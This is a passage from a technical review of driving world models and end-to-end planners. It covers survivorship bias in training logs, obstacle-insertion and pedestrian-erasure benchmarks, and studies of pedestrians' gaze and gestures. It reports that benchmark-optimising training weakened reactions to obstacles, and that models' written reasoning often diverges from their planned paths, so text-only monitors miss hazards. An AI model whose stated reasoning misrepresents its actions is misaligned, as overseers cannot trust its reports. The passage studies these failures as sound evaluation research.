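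To fix this, they took safe recordings, bent the car's path toward a wall, another road user or the edge of the road, and calculated what the grid would look like from the new path. These invented failures made up one in five training samples. They then used each version of the model to train a driving policy and scored the policy on NAVSIM.

| Driving policy (Yan and colleagues) | Overlap of forecast and true scene (%) | NAVSIM score |
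|---|---|---|
| No world model | not applicable | 88.1 |
| Trained with a standard model | 30.9 | 85.3 |
| With invented failures added | 37.2 | 89.1 |
| With changes to the network and loss as well | 40.2 | 89.3 |
| With a more detailed reward as well | 40.2 | 89.8 |

Training with the optimistic model made the policy worse than training without a world model. The invented failures account for about two-thirds of the improvement in overlap and most of the recovery in the driving score. But overlap is measured over the whole scene, and Yan and colleagues don't report it separately for the area around the car's path, where the danger is. Raising the share of invented failures to half the samples lowered the driving score to 87.4.

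The data contributed less in ReSim, which adds 88,000 clips from the driving simulator CARLA, some with random steering and speed, to about four million clips of human driving. In a test of choosing between two paths, similar to the Wisconsin one, Vista scored 59.2 out of 100, ReSim without the simulated clips scored 69.7, and the full ReSim scored 74.1. The simulated clips account for less than a third of the gain over Vista. Together, the two studies make it likely that examples of failure help, but they don't establish how much of the jump to 86% in the Wisconsin test came from those examples.

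The bias isn't limited to JEPAs. It also appears in Vista, GEM and ReSim, which generate video, and in the occupancy models, which reproduce a labelled grid. Reconstruction doesn't prevent it. If no recording shows a car driving into a van, no training example penalises the model for making the van vanish just before impact.

### The curse of rarity

This problem differs from what Liu and Feng call the curse of rarity, though the two are easy to confuse. Liu and Feng argue that the difficulty comes from the combination of rare events and a vast number of variables, such as weather, road layout and the habits of other road users. Whether dangerous events follow a long-tailed distribution makes little difference, they argue. In perception for driving, ordinary examples often outnumber dangerous ones by more than a million to one, while the usual ways of rebalancing data can handle ratios up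 to about a thousand to one. The curse of rarity gets worse as a car becomes safer, because the car encounters fewer of the events it still needs to learn from.

When useful examples are rare among millions of ordinary frames, a larger log or more weight on the rare frames can help the model learn from them. Extra weight doesn't correct survivorship bias, because the examples the model needs are missing from the log. If an engineer gives each of the 10,000 cut-ins a hundred times its normal weight, the model effectively trains on a million cut-ins, all of which ended safely.

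Liu and Feng's first remedy is to collect or generate more data on rare events. For a world model, those data must include bad outcomes, because near misses show which situations are dangerous but not what would have happened if nobody had reacted. Their second remedy is better generalisation and reasoning, since people learn to drive in under a hundred hours without crashing repeatedly. The third is to reduce the number of dangerous situations, for example with formal safety rules or roadside sensors.

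Accident videos show the outcomes missing from ordinary driving data, but they have the opposite selection bias. MM-AU includes drives because they ended in accidents, so a model can learn from it what a collision looks like but not how often similar situations lead to one.

### Can a world model supply the missing crashes?

A generative model could invent dangerous events that recordings lack. Waymo (2026), which operates driverless taxis, describes a world model that generates matching camera images and lidar readings (distances measured with laser pulses). Engineers can control it by specifying the car's actions, the layout of the scene or a written description. It has generated scenes with a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, an elephant on the road and a vehicle driving the wrong way. Waymo adapted the model from Google DeepMind's general world model, Genie 3, and says that Genie 3's training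 on a very large and varied set of videos lets Waymo explore situations its own cars have never recorded.

That is a reasonable answer for the elephant, because ordinary videos show what elephants look like and how they walk, but it is less convincing for crashes. ReSim also began with a general video generator, yet adding simulated dangerous driving improved it. *Ctrl-Crash* (2025), which describes a generator built for car crashes, reports that video diffusion models struggle to produce realistic crashes because most driving datasets contain few of them. Genie 3 was trained on far more than driving data and may have learned more about collisions, but Waymo's announcement includes no comparison with real crashes. The Wisconsin test would be a natural one to run.

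If an engineer specifies the path that leads to a crash, a world model may not need to predict the crash, only draw it. The Wisconsin team used another program to plan paths that brought a vehicle or pedestrian into conflict with the car in 158 nuScenes scenes, then gave its world model the corresponding boxes. When a box moved sideways by a metre, the generated vehicle moved by about 0.96 metres and the generated pedestrian by about 0.84. *CounterScene* (Jing, Hao and colleagues, 2026) similarly starts with a safe traffic scene, identifies the road user whose behaviour matters most and removes that road user's safety margins.

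Prescribing the conflict works well for testing whether a car brakes in time, because the test needs only a realistic approach, not a realistic impact. However, the Wisconsin model was trained on crashes, and a model that wasn't might not follow the boxes as closely. If the gap stopped closing in the generated video, the driving software would pass without having avoided anything. Engineers can check for this by comparing the distances in the video with the ones they specified.

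Ma and colleagues warn that "Generability is not credibility". A model's ability to generate a scene doesn't show that the scene is likely enough to influence how a car should drive. A car trained on too many scenes with wrong-way drivers could become so cautious that it brakes for no reason and gets hit from behind. Engineers need a separate estimate of how often each kind of event occurs on real roads.

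Replaying a recorded drive with a different action has a further problem. Waymo gives the example of checking whether its car could safely have driven more confidently instead of yielding. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, point out that driving models usually answer such questions from the history $H$ before the decision and the new action $a'$. They ignore $F^+$, the recording of what happened next. The model therefore samples from the first of these distributions, when the question is about the second:

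$$p(Y\mid H,a') \qquad\text{and}\qquad p(Y_{a'}\mid H,F^+).$$

Here $Y$ is the video that follows, and $Y_{a'}$ is the video that would have followed in this same episode if the car had taken action $a'$. Suppose a red car pulled out of a side street shortly after the decision. Nothing in $H$ shows that the red car was coming, so the model may generate an empty junction and make the bolder action look safe. Even a model with no survivorship bias could make this mistake.

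A real traffic scene can't be rerun with a different action, so the researchers replayed identical scenes in the CARLA simulator with different actions. Neither type of model they tested could match the replays by predicting them directly. Results improved substantially when they shifted the recorded images to the new camera position and had the model fill in only what the recording didn't show. This works for about a second after the action changes, before other drivers have had time to respond.

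Companies already train driving systems in generated scenes. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that a driving policy collided less often after further training in scenes from the company's world model. But Xiaomi used the same model to build the test scenes. If that model tends to make obstacles vanish, the training would reward careless driving and the test would not penalise it. Starting some tests from recorded crashes would help reveal this flaw, because the world model doesn't determine how those crashes ended.

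## Driving models tested with obstacles added to real scenes

A driving model can plan a path straight through a pedestrian even though it has encoded that the pedestrian is there. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) inserted pedestrians and stationary cars into real driving scenes, directly in the moving car's path, and measured how much six driving models changed their plans. Most plans changed too little to avoid a collision, including many that followed a written instruction to slow down or stop.

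### Pairs of scenes that differ in one object

The test uses 3,228 moments from NAVSIM, the benchmark of recorded drives, and 1,045 from a dataset published by NVIDIA, all with the car moving at 5 to 40 kilometres an hour. Theodoridis and colleagues made three edited versions of each scene, adding a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car. They placed a 3D model of the object where the car's front bumper was 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds later in the real drive, so a car that kept to its recorded path would hit it. The object appears in the right place in successive frames and camera views. A program checked that only the pixels of the object and its shadow had changed.

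Each model planned the next four seconds twice, once from the original images and once from the edited ones, with the same speed, route and random seed. Theodoridis and colleagues then scored both plans in the scene with the obstacle:

$$\Delta P = P(y_{\text{edited}}) - P(y_{\text{original}}).$$

$P$ is the percentage of plans in which the car does not cause a collision. On NAVSIM, the plan must also stay on the drivable part of the road. The plan $y_{\text{original}}$ comes from images without the obstacle, so its score is what the model would get by ignoring the obstacle. If the car was about to stop for a red light anyway, both plans may be safe, and the model gets no credit for the stop.

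Only the added obstacle can explain a change in the plan between the original and edited versions of a scene. In ordinary recordings, streets with people in the road also tend to be busy, and cars on them are usually already moving slowly, so a cautious plan could be a response to any of these.

Many of these collisions should have been easy to avoid. At a constant speed $v$, an obstacle $\tau$ seconds ahead is $v\tau$ metres away, and stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of

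$$\frac{v^2}{2v\tau}=\frac{v}{2\tau}.$$

At 20 kilometres an hour, a car two seconds from a collision must brake at 1.4 metres per second squared to stop in time, which is gentle braking. At half a second, it must brake at 5.6, which is close to an emergency stop. Some of the half-second collisions were unavoidable even under full braking, but excluding them changed $\Delta P$ by at most 0.2 percentage points.

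### How six models reacted

Four of the models build on vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. They are NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, AutoVLA, and the model from *ReCogDrive* (2025), which adds a separate diffusion network to generate the car's path.

The other two build on video generators and are closer to the world models of earlier sections. *DriveWAM* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) first generates a compressed version of the coming video and then infers the driving that fits it. *SimWAM* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses video prediction only as a training signal and plans directly from the current image.

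The table gives the safety gain $\Delta P$, in percentage points, when the obstacle was two seconds ahead.

| Model | Scenes | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | NAVSIM | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| ReCogDrive | NAVSIM | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| DriveWAM | NAVSIM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| SimWAM | NAVSIM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | NVIDIA | 35.1 | 35.7 | 25.7 |
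| Alpamayo 2 | NVIDIA | 34.1 | 15.9 | 25.2 |

The first four models hardly reacted. When they failed to avoid a collision, they reduced the speed at contact by less than 2 kilometres an hour on average. When a crossing pedestrian was added, 35% of AutoVLA's plans moved by less than 5 centimetres on average. The Alpamayo models did much better, but 62% of plans were unsafe even in the best case, which was Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead.

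The models may have disregarded the inserted objects because they looked fake. An ordinary object detector found the obstacle in 99.3% of the edited front-camera images, so the images contained the information, though this doesn't establish that the driving models encoded it. But three of the models also failed with real obstacles. Theodoridis and colleagues took 308 unedited images in which a stationary vehicle stood a few metres ahead of a slow or stopped car, and gave ReCogDrive, DriveWAM and SimWAM a false speed input that had the car approaching the vehicle fast. These models receive only one frame, so nothing in the image contradicted the false speed. When the car was 1.5 seconds from the vehicle at that speed, at most 1% of their plans were safe, although a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared or less would have been enough to avoid a collision. At two seconds, 23% to 29% were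 safe.

### Written reasoning and planned braking

The Alpamayo models write a short explanation before they plan, which gives some evidence of what they have encoded. When Theodoridis and colleagues inserted a pedestrian, the models in the vast majority of cases mentioned the pedestrian and wrote that the car should slow down or stop, but the path they planned usually didn't include enough braking. In those cases the model had encoded the pedestrian, because it could hardly have mentioned one otherwise.

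The difference in safety between Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2 came mainly from how hard they braked. Alpamayo 1.5 recognised that the standing pedestrian was in the lane in 60% of cases, and Alpamayo 2 did so in 56%. But over the last half-second of the plan, the inserted pedestrian slowed Alpamayo 1.5 by an average of 13.0 kilometres an hour and Alpamayo 2 by only 7.7.

The failure with stationary cars looks different. The explanations described the inserted car as stationary in only 33% of cases for Alpamayo 1.5 and 24% for Alpamayo 2. Alpamayo 1.5's most common explanation was that it should keep its distance, which makes sense behind a moving vehicle. The model may have encoded the car but wrongly forecast that it would drive on, or it may never have encoded that the car was stationary.

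A separate network, the action expert, turns the images and the explanation into a path. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super combines a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with a 2-billion-parameter action expert. To find out how much the explanation affects the path, Theodoridis and colleagues swapped explanations between the two scenes of a pair. For example, the action expert received images showing a pedestrian with the explanation written for the empty road.

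Showing the models the obstacle improved safety more than describing it in text. When the obstacle was visible, the explanation written for that scene helped further. But Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2 still collided in most cases, even when the researchers replaced the explanation with an order to stop immediately. The order raised Alpamayo 1.5's share of collision-free plans by 7 to 15 percentage points, depending on the obstacle. No replacement text changed Alpamayo 2's share by more than 2.6 percentage points.

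The text can also describe the path poorly. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) examined 155 scenes in which Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would move left or right. The path ended on the stated side in 71 of them, no better than chance. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes. Manalu and colleagues also erased objects named in the explanations. The new explanations no longer mentioned those objects, but the new paths didn't always follow the new explanations.

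A model may also detect a hazard that its explanation leaves out. *Commit2Drive* (2026) tests another driving model, ORION, by comparing its written answers to questions about hazards with the output of its perception network. The two disagreed on 12.9% of frames, and the written answer was wrong in 84% of those cases. A monitor that reads only the text would therefore miss some hazards that the model has detected.

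### Higher scores with weaker reactions

ReCogDrive and SimWAM have public checkpoints from several stages of training, so Theodoridis and colleagues could trace when the reactions weakened. ReCogDrive's training starts by teaching its vision-language model driving tasks. Both systems learn to imitate recorded human paths, and then reinforcement learning trains them to score highly on NAVSIM. The safety gains below are for obstacles two seconds ahead and speeds under 20 kilometres an hour.

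| Model and training stage | NAVSIM score | Gain, standing pedestrian | Gain, stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, driving tasks | 84.1 | 5.0 | 10.4 |
| ReCogDrive, imitation | 86.5 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| ReCogDrive, reinforcement | 90.8 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| SimWAM, imitation | 90.3 | 2.1 | 6.1 |
| SimWAM, reinforcement | 91.9 | 1.3 | 4.1 |

Each training stage raised the benchmark score and weakened the reaction to obstacles. This is plausibly because ordinary recordings rarely require an emergency stop, so a model can improve its score while losing the ability to make one. Between its first two stages, ReCogDrive also changed how it produces a path, which is another possible cause of the largest drop. The reactions were already weak at the start, so later training can explain only part of the failure.

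The NAVSIM score improved as reactions to the added obstacles weakened, which is worrying for anyone using it to choose a model. A developer who kept the checkpoint with the best score would have kept the one that reacted least.

### Retraining only the action head

More reinforcement learning on dangerous scenes may not fix this, because it can only strengthen plans that the model already produces. Theodoridis and colleagues sampled 32 plans from the imitation-trained version of ReCogDrive for each of 300 scenes with an obstacle. Only 1.3% of the scenes yielded a safe plan that training would have reinforced.

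They therefore wrote the correct plans themselves. Each target plan follows the recorded path but brakes at a constant rate to stop one metre before the obstacle. If $v_0$ is the car's speed and $\Delta s$ the distance to the stopping point, the deceleration is

$$a=\min\left(\frac{v_0^2}{2\Delta s},\,8\right)$$

in metres per second squared, where 8 is a common estimate of the hardest braking a car can manage on a dry road.

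A third of the training samples had obstacles in the path and used these targets. Another third had the same kinds of object off to the side, and the rest were unedited scenes. For both of these groups, the target was the path the human driver had taken. Without the objects at the side, the model could have learned to brake whenever it detected traces of editing. Training took 276 update steps and changed only the action head, the network that produces the path, while the vision-language model stayed frozen.

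Retraining raised the average safety gain across all obstacles and distances from 0.5 to 41.4 points, while the NAVSIM score fell only from 86.2 to 86.0. The retrained model also braked for camels, horses, cows, deer and sheep, none of which had appeared in the added training scenes, and the safety gain for these animals rose from 0.1 to 28.1 points. In the unedited images of real stationary vehicles, the share of safe plans rose from 6.8% to 54.2%, so the model hadn't just learned to recognise edited pictures.

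This is good evidence that the original model had information about the obstacle but failed to use it. The retrained action head, in effect a large probe, had to find the obstacle in features from a frozen network, so those features must already have contained information about whether the path was blocked. The head also succeeded on animals and unedited scenes, which makes it unlikely that it had just memorised its training examples.

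The repaired model is still far from safe. Many of its plans end in a collision, including some collisions half a second into the plan that no braking could prevent. In 0.9% of cases without an inserted obstacle, it planned to travel at least 20% less distance than before the repair. If a car replanned twice a second and these cases were independent, that would happen about once a minute. Some of the slowdowns may be justified, but driving tests would have to show whether the rest are harmless.

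### A probe finds the obstacle and the plan hits it

About a month earlier, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) published a similar conclusion about Alpamayo 1.5 in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, using a different method. They built matched scenes in the CARLA simulator, with and without a stationary obstacle, and trained a linear probe on the model's visual features. Given one scene of each kind, the probe scored the scene with the obstacle higher 99.8% of the time. Yet 58% of the model's plans for scenes with an obstacle ran into it. At 8 metres from the obstacle, most plans braked nearly to a stop, but too late.

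Cercola and colleagues argue that the car's own recent speed dominates the plan. When they withheld the speed history, the planned motion along the road changed about ten times as much as when they blanked the cameras. Some of this difference is expected, because any planner needs the car's speed to predict where it will be in a few seconds. Stronger evidence comes from a test in which they turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, 8 metres ahead. The share of explanations in which the car had to stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

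The researchers also made the model brake without changing any of its weights. The action expert refines each path in several steps, and at each step they pushed the path away from any that would reach the obstacle. When they used the obstacle's exact position, the share of plans that hit it fell from 58% to 14.5%, and every remaining collision involved an obstacle only 8 metres away. The unchanged action expert could therefore produce safe braking but normally didn't.

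In another test, the researchers estimated the obstacle's presence and distance from the model's own visual features instead of supplying them. The share of plans that hit the obstacle at new sites in the simulator fell from 65% to 12%, which shows that the model already contained most of the information needed to avoid the collision.

The estimates did not carry over to a second simulator, which reconstructs real drives. After retraining on images from that simulator, the readout could detect vehicles but still had trouble telling a stopped car from a moving one. This fits the Alpamayo explanations that described a stationary car as traffic to follow. The evidence that these models encode an obstacle's presence is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they encode its lack of motion.

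Together, the two studies show that a model's failure to react to a hazard doesn't prove that it failed to encode the hazard. But this result is no reason to assume that encoders trained by latent prediction also encode hazards, because they don't learn from text that mentions pedestrians and cars, which encourages a vision-language model to encode them.

### Removing pedestrians instead of adding them

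Inserted obstacles are always somewhat artificial. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead erased real pedestrians near the car's path from recordings and filled in the background. An independent detector still found the pedestrian in 8.5% of the edited images. The researchers tested six driving models, including AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5.

The important cases are the 787 in which the plan made without the pedestrian in the images would pass within a metre of them. In only 15 of these (1.9%) did including the pedestrian both move the plan and increase its distance from the pedestrian by at least half a metre. A filter that made the images look like night moved the plans of all six models further than erasing the pedestrian did, although lighting alone gives no reason to take a different path.

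The 1.9% figure rests on limited evidence. The car was stationary in most of the recordings, so Yang and colleagues gave the models a false speed of 4 or 8 metres a second. For models that receive several past frames, the images contradicted that speed. Only 53 cases used the true speeds, and the models avoided the obstacle in one of them. The study also didn't examine the models' internal representations, so it can't show whether a model lost the information about a pedestrian or kept it but didn't use it.

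It does show how a model can appear safe without reacting to anyone. One of the six, DiffusionDrive, planned to travel about half as far as the human driver did. At a stated speed of 8 metres a second, 7.6% of its plans hit the pedestrian. SimLingo planned to travel more than twice as far as the human, and 40.5% of its plans hit the pedestrian. Erasing the pedestrian from the images changed each collision rate by less than 4 percentage points. DiffusionDrive was safer mostly because its plans were short, and it would lose that protection if further training made them longer.

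### One plan, one kind of hazard

ReactBench-AD scores a single plan, but a real car replans many times a second and might brake harder as it gets closer. Cercola and colleagues tested this by letting Alpamayo 1.5 replan as it drove through reconstructions of real drives. Placing a stationary car 40 metres ahead raised the rate of front-end collisions from about one run in four to about four in five. In a second test, they stopped a car that was already in the scene. Of the 24 runs in which the model had to brake to avoid it, 13 ended in contact. Replanning often failed to prevent a collision in these tests, but nobody has run the same check on the other five models.

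The hazard in ReactBench-AD is always something close by in the car's path. *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) covers 21 kinds of hazard, including damaged road surfaces and conflicts at traffic signals. It adds these to real scenes with an image-editing model and tests seven planners, whose plans entered the danger zone in 78% to 92% of cases. The image editor may also alter other parts of the picture, so the test is less controlled than ReactBench-AD. Neither benchmark isolates the gaze and gestures that precede a step into the road, and a model could encode a person in its path while dropping these subtler cues.

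The internal tests also covered only models built on vision-language models, so the cause of the failure is still unknown for the two built on video generators. DriveWAM infers its driving from the video it has just generated, so if the pedestrian vanished from that video, nothing in it would call for braking. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* found the same kind of falsely safe forecast in other video models. Researchers could check for this by decoding the generated video for each edited scene. If a probe can find the pedestrian in the encoded input but the video omits them, the forecast is at fault. A video that shows the car hitting the pedestrian would mean that the model predicted the collision and still planned to drive that way.

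## Studies of pedestrians' and drivers' signals of intent

The obstacles in ReactBench-AD were already in the car's path when each test began. On real roads, people often give some warning before they move. A pedestrian looks for a gap in the traffic, a cyclist raises an arm, or a driver switches on an indicator. These signals fill few pixels and often last less than a second. Keeping them helps a model trained to forecast movement only if its forecasts reach far enough ahead to include the movement that follows.

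### A glance at the kerb

Suppose half of the pedestrians who stop at a kerb are about to cross. They set off after one second and walk at 1.5 metres a second, while the others stay put. Half of all the pedestrians glance at the traffic when they stop. Of those who glance, 80% cross, compared with 20% of those who don't.

A tenth of a second after the glance, everyone is still at the kerb, so a forecast of position is perfect with or without it. After three seconds, the people who crossed have walked 3 metres. A model without the glance does best by placing everyone at 1.5 metres, which gives a squared error of 2.25. With the glance, the best forecast for someone who looked is 2.4 metres, and the expected error is

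$$0.8\times(3-2.4)^2+0.2\times(0-2.4)^2=1.44.$$

The error for people who didn't look is the same, so the glance removes 36% of the total. (Real pedestrians don't all wait exactly one second, so the glance would be worth a little at a tenth of a second too.)

A model with a short time step can still forecast three seconds ahead by feeding its output back 30 times. But if it is trained on the error at one step at a time, the pedestrian's glance improves the position forecast only at the step when the pedestrian sets off, because position and speed are enough at the other 29. A half-second glance also ends before the pedestrian sets off, so the latent state would have to retain it until then.

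Li, Feng and Krueger (2026), in *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces*, used real eye movements to measure the effect of the forecast distance. They had 51 people in virtual-reality headsets walk across a simulated shopping street as automated shuttles approached. A small network forecast the next two seconds of walking from the previous two. One version received each person's past path, speed and distance from the shuttles, and another also received their gaze direction.

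| Forecast distance | Error without gaze (cm) | Error with gaze (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 1.0 seconds | 3.51 | 3.38 |
| 1.5 seconds | 12.47 | 11.95 |
| 2.0 seconds | 23.90 | 22.95 |

Gaze didn't improve predictions half a second ahead, but it reduced the error by about 4% for predictions one second or more ahead. This gain is much smaller than in the kerb example, partly because everyone in the experiment was walking to a fixed goal, so gaze could help predict when and where they would cross but not whether they would. The averages also include people already walking steadily, so gaze may help more at moments of hesitation than the averages show.

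A car would probably gain less because it has no eye tracker. Head direction, the usual substitute for eye tracking, reduced the two-second error by 3%. A simple label for whether the person was looking at a shuttle didn't reduce it.

### Gaze, posture and indicator lights

Most research on crossing prediction uses two dashcam video datasets. JAAD (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving), from 2016, has 346 short clips labeled with what pedestrians do, including whether they look at the car or gesture to it. PIE (Pedestrian Intention Estimation), from 2019, covers six hours of driving. *Coupling Intent and Action for Pedestrian Crossing Behavior Prediction* (2021) counts 686 pedestrians in JAAD and 1,842 in PIE. PIE also labels the intention to cross separately from the act, as *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) points out. This is useful because someone who wants to cross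 may wait for the car to pass.

Both are still standard tests. *TrajFusionNet+* (2026) gives its model 0.53 seconds of video and has it predict whether the pedestrian will cross one to two seconds later. A glance can be informative that far ahead, but the clip is too short to include one that ended a second before the prediction.

Early work found a moderate benefit from gaze and posture. In *RNN-based Pedestrian Crossing Prediction using Activity and Pose-related Features* (2020), adding looking direction, body orientation and a few other variables raised average precision from 75.6% to 80.0%. Average precision measures how well the model ranks pedestrians who cross above those who don't. Body orientation and looking direction had the most influence individually.

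More recent work suggests that legs are especially informative. *Legs Over Arms* (Le, Song and Xiao, 2026) forecast four seconds of walking from two seconds of observations by a mobile robot among pedestrians. Adding the 3D positions of leg joints reduced the average error of the best of six forecasts by 13%, compared with 3% for upper-body joints and 5% for the whole skeleton. Oddly, the legs alone did better than the whole skeleton, perhaps partly because of chance differences between training runs. The benefit also depended on good measurements. With joints located in 2D images, it shrank to about 2% on the same dataset, though it was 7% on another whose camera captured people's full height. *SGNetPose+* (Ghiya, AlShami and Kalita, 2025) also improved forecasts on JAAD and PIE by adding skeletons or joint angles to bounding boxes, the rectangles that detectors draw around road users.

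A pedestrian's glance can come before a step, whereas leg joints mostly reveal a step that has already begun. *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gaze helps predict if a person will walk or yield in the next second. A fine-tuned vision-language model was right 77.7% of the time using only virtual-reality video from the pedestrian's own viewpoint, and about 83% when it also received the person's gaze and motion. Some of this gain must come from motion, because the researchers defined "crossing" by walking speed.

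*Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving in Road Construction Zones* (2026) found that retraining its model without the driver's gaze changed both measures of error by less than 1%, while removing the driver's control inputs raised the average error by 17%. Steering and braking change a car's path almost immediately, so gaze may add little information beyond them.

Indicators are the least studied of these signals. *TLD* (2024) introduced the first large dataset with separate labels for brake lights and indicators, but nobody seems to have published an experiment that removes indicators from a forecasting model and measures the effect. An indicator signal lasts longer than a glance, but the light flashes. At 90 flashes a minute, each dark phase lasts about a third of a second, so if a model receives three frames a tenth of a second apart, the light can be off in all of them.

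### When position and speed are nearly enough

Several results suggest that a forecaster can do without most of these signals. *Is attention to bounding boxes all you need for pedestrian action prediction?* (2021) predicted crossings from bounding boxes alone and outperformed the best models at the time, which used richer inputs. In the same study, 26 people who were shown only the boxes predicted correctly 70% of the time, relying mainly on speed, direction and changes in the box's size and shape. A review, *Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction* (2024), cites evidence that models can remain accurate using only the box, body pose, the area around the pedestrian and the car's speed.

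*Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (2025) removed all information about pedestrian behaviour from its model and kept position, vehicle motion and surroundings. Accuracy was still 88% on PIE and 90% on the full JAAD set, but only 68% on the part of JAAD that focuses on people who are crossing or about to cross.

The make-up of the datasets probably explains much of that gap. According to *TrajFusionNet* (2025), the full JAAD set adds 2,100 pedestrians who are away from the road and don't cross. A model can classify most of them by position alone. It can also use the car's speed to predict crossing, because a human driver who has noticed someone about to cross may already be braking. A driverless car can't rely on that clue, because it has to decide for itself whether to brake.

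These results are good evidence that position and speed predict most crossings. The hard cases are people who stand still and then step out, and an average over all pedestrians gives them little weight. If bounding boxes alone do nearly as well on average, ignoring pedestrians' glances adds little to a model's error, so training does little to preserve that information.

### Whether vision-language models recognise gestures

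Traffic officers use hand signals to instruct cars, and these signals can override lights and signs, as *RSC-GestureNet* (2026) notes. Software must recognise them in continuous video while the officer's arms move from one command to the next. Pedestrians gesture less often. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer, 2025) cites research that found explicit communication in only 2.7% of road crossings.

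Bossen and colleagues filmed an actor making gestures such as "stop", "reverse" and "follow" against a white wall, one to two metres from the camera. Three open vision-language models sorted eight-frame segments into nine classes. Their F1 scores, which penalise both misses and false alarms, ranged from 0.14 to 0.39. Captions written by licensed drivers scored 0.70 when sorted into the same classes, so the short segments were hard for people too. One model answered "stop" for 56 of 62 segments. The best model confused "reverse" with "stop", which could leave a car blocking an ambulance. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) also reports pilot evidence that such models are unreliable with traffic gestures, and proposes adding sound, since a whistle or siren can indicate that someone is directing traffic.

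Gestures on real streets are often much less clear than an actor's. In *Understanding Pedestrian Gesture Misrecognition*, Tran, Yu and colleagues (2025) found gestures directed at the car in only 23 of JAAD's 346 clips. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 50 frames from each of these clips and took a majority vote over three prompts. GPT-4o missed the gesture or was uncertain in 21 of the 23. In 16 of those, the gesture was subtle and quick, such as a nod or a small wave at waist height. One labelled nod was so slight that a researcher couldn't find it after repeated viewing. GPT-4o was also wrong or uncertain on 26 of 46 clips without gestures.

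A model can recognise a gesture and still choose the wrong response. *SafeGesture* (Kim, Afroogh and Jiao, 2026) combined 600 photographs of six hand gestures with eight written scenarios, two of them on roads. Models had to name the gesture and choose one of five responses, such as stopping immediately or asking a human to check. GPT-4o named 98.4% of the gestures correctly but chose the right response only 53.3% of the time. Always choosing the most common answer for each scenario, without any image, would have scored 58.3%, although GPT-4o beat that rule on a score that weights all five responses equally. Giving the models the gesture's name as text raised no model's accuracy by more than 3.2 percentage points.

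That pattern resembles the Alpamayo models' failure to use information when they described a pedestrian and then planned too little braking. But the correct answers in SafeGesture are partly a matter of opinion. A still photograph of an open palm could show a greeting or a command to stop, and a finger held to the lips has no settled meaning at a pedestrian crossing. The answers to the 4,800 test items also come from only 48 judgements about which response fits which gesture and scenario.

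All the models named in these three studies date from early 2025 or before, and current ones are much stronger. The tested models are also general-purpose models, not driving systems. The tests are therefore better evidence of what makes gestures difficult than of how a current driverless car would respond to them.

### What boxes and tracks leave out

In a traditional driving pipeline, a detector turns each image into boxes, a tracker links the boxes over time, and a forecaster receives the resulting tracks. If two pedestrians stand still at the same kerb, one checking for traffic and the other reading a phone, and their boxes are the same size, the forecaster gets the same input for both.

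Some learned world models have the same limitation. The one in *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Driving* (2025) describes other road users by position, heading, size, velocity and similar quantities, then compresses one second of data on up to 64 of them into two vectors. *Dream to Drive with Predictive Individual World Model* (2025) says its model's latent states capture vehicles' intentions, but the model infers these from past trajectories. It can therefore anticipate a lane change once a car starts drifting toward the next lane, but not while the car is only signalling.

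End-to-end training, in which one system learns to drive directly from camera images, could recover these signals because the images still contain them. Bossen and colleagues doubt it will without specific training on gestures. If an officer waves traffic through while the light is green, a model can learn the right action from the light alone. It can learn to follow the officer only from recordings in which the officer's gestures contradict the light, and those are rare.

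Extra training outputs might help world models retain signals of intent. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains a model's latent state to predict lane position and the relative positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. Engineers could add outputs for whether a pedestrian is looking at the car or an indicator is flashing, if they had the labels.

### The missing test of world models

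No published study appears to have probed a world model's latent state for a pedestrian's gaze, a traffic gesture or an indicator light. The claim that predictive training makes world models drop such signals is therefore untested. It rests on theory and on experiments with artificial images.

Existing probes of driving models don't test for pedestrians' and drivers' signals of intent. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests driving models for information about the future movement of surrounding vehicles, and *Drive-HWM* (2026) tests a world model for the car's own future motion and the consistency of motion over time. *SafeDriveVLA* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It uses 5,095 clips that began without a hazard and probes the forecasts of a world model built on Meta's V-JEPA 2 encoder for hazards up to 2.5 seconds later. The probe ranked a hazardous clip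 above a safe one 70% to 74% of the time, compared with 63% to 68% when it used only the first frame's latent state. The forecasts therefore contained some information about upcoming hazards, but the test doesn't show whether it came from people's signals or from the layout and motion of the scene.

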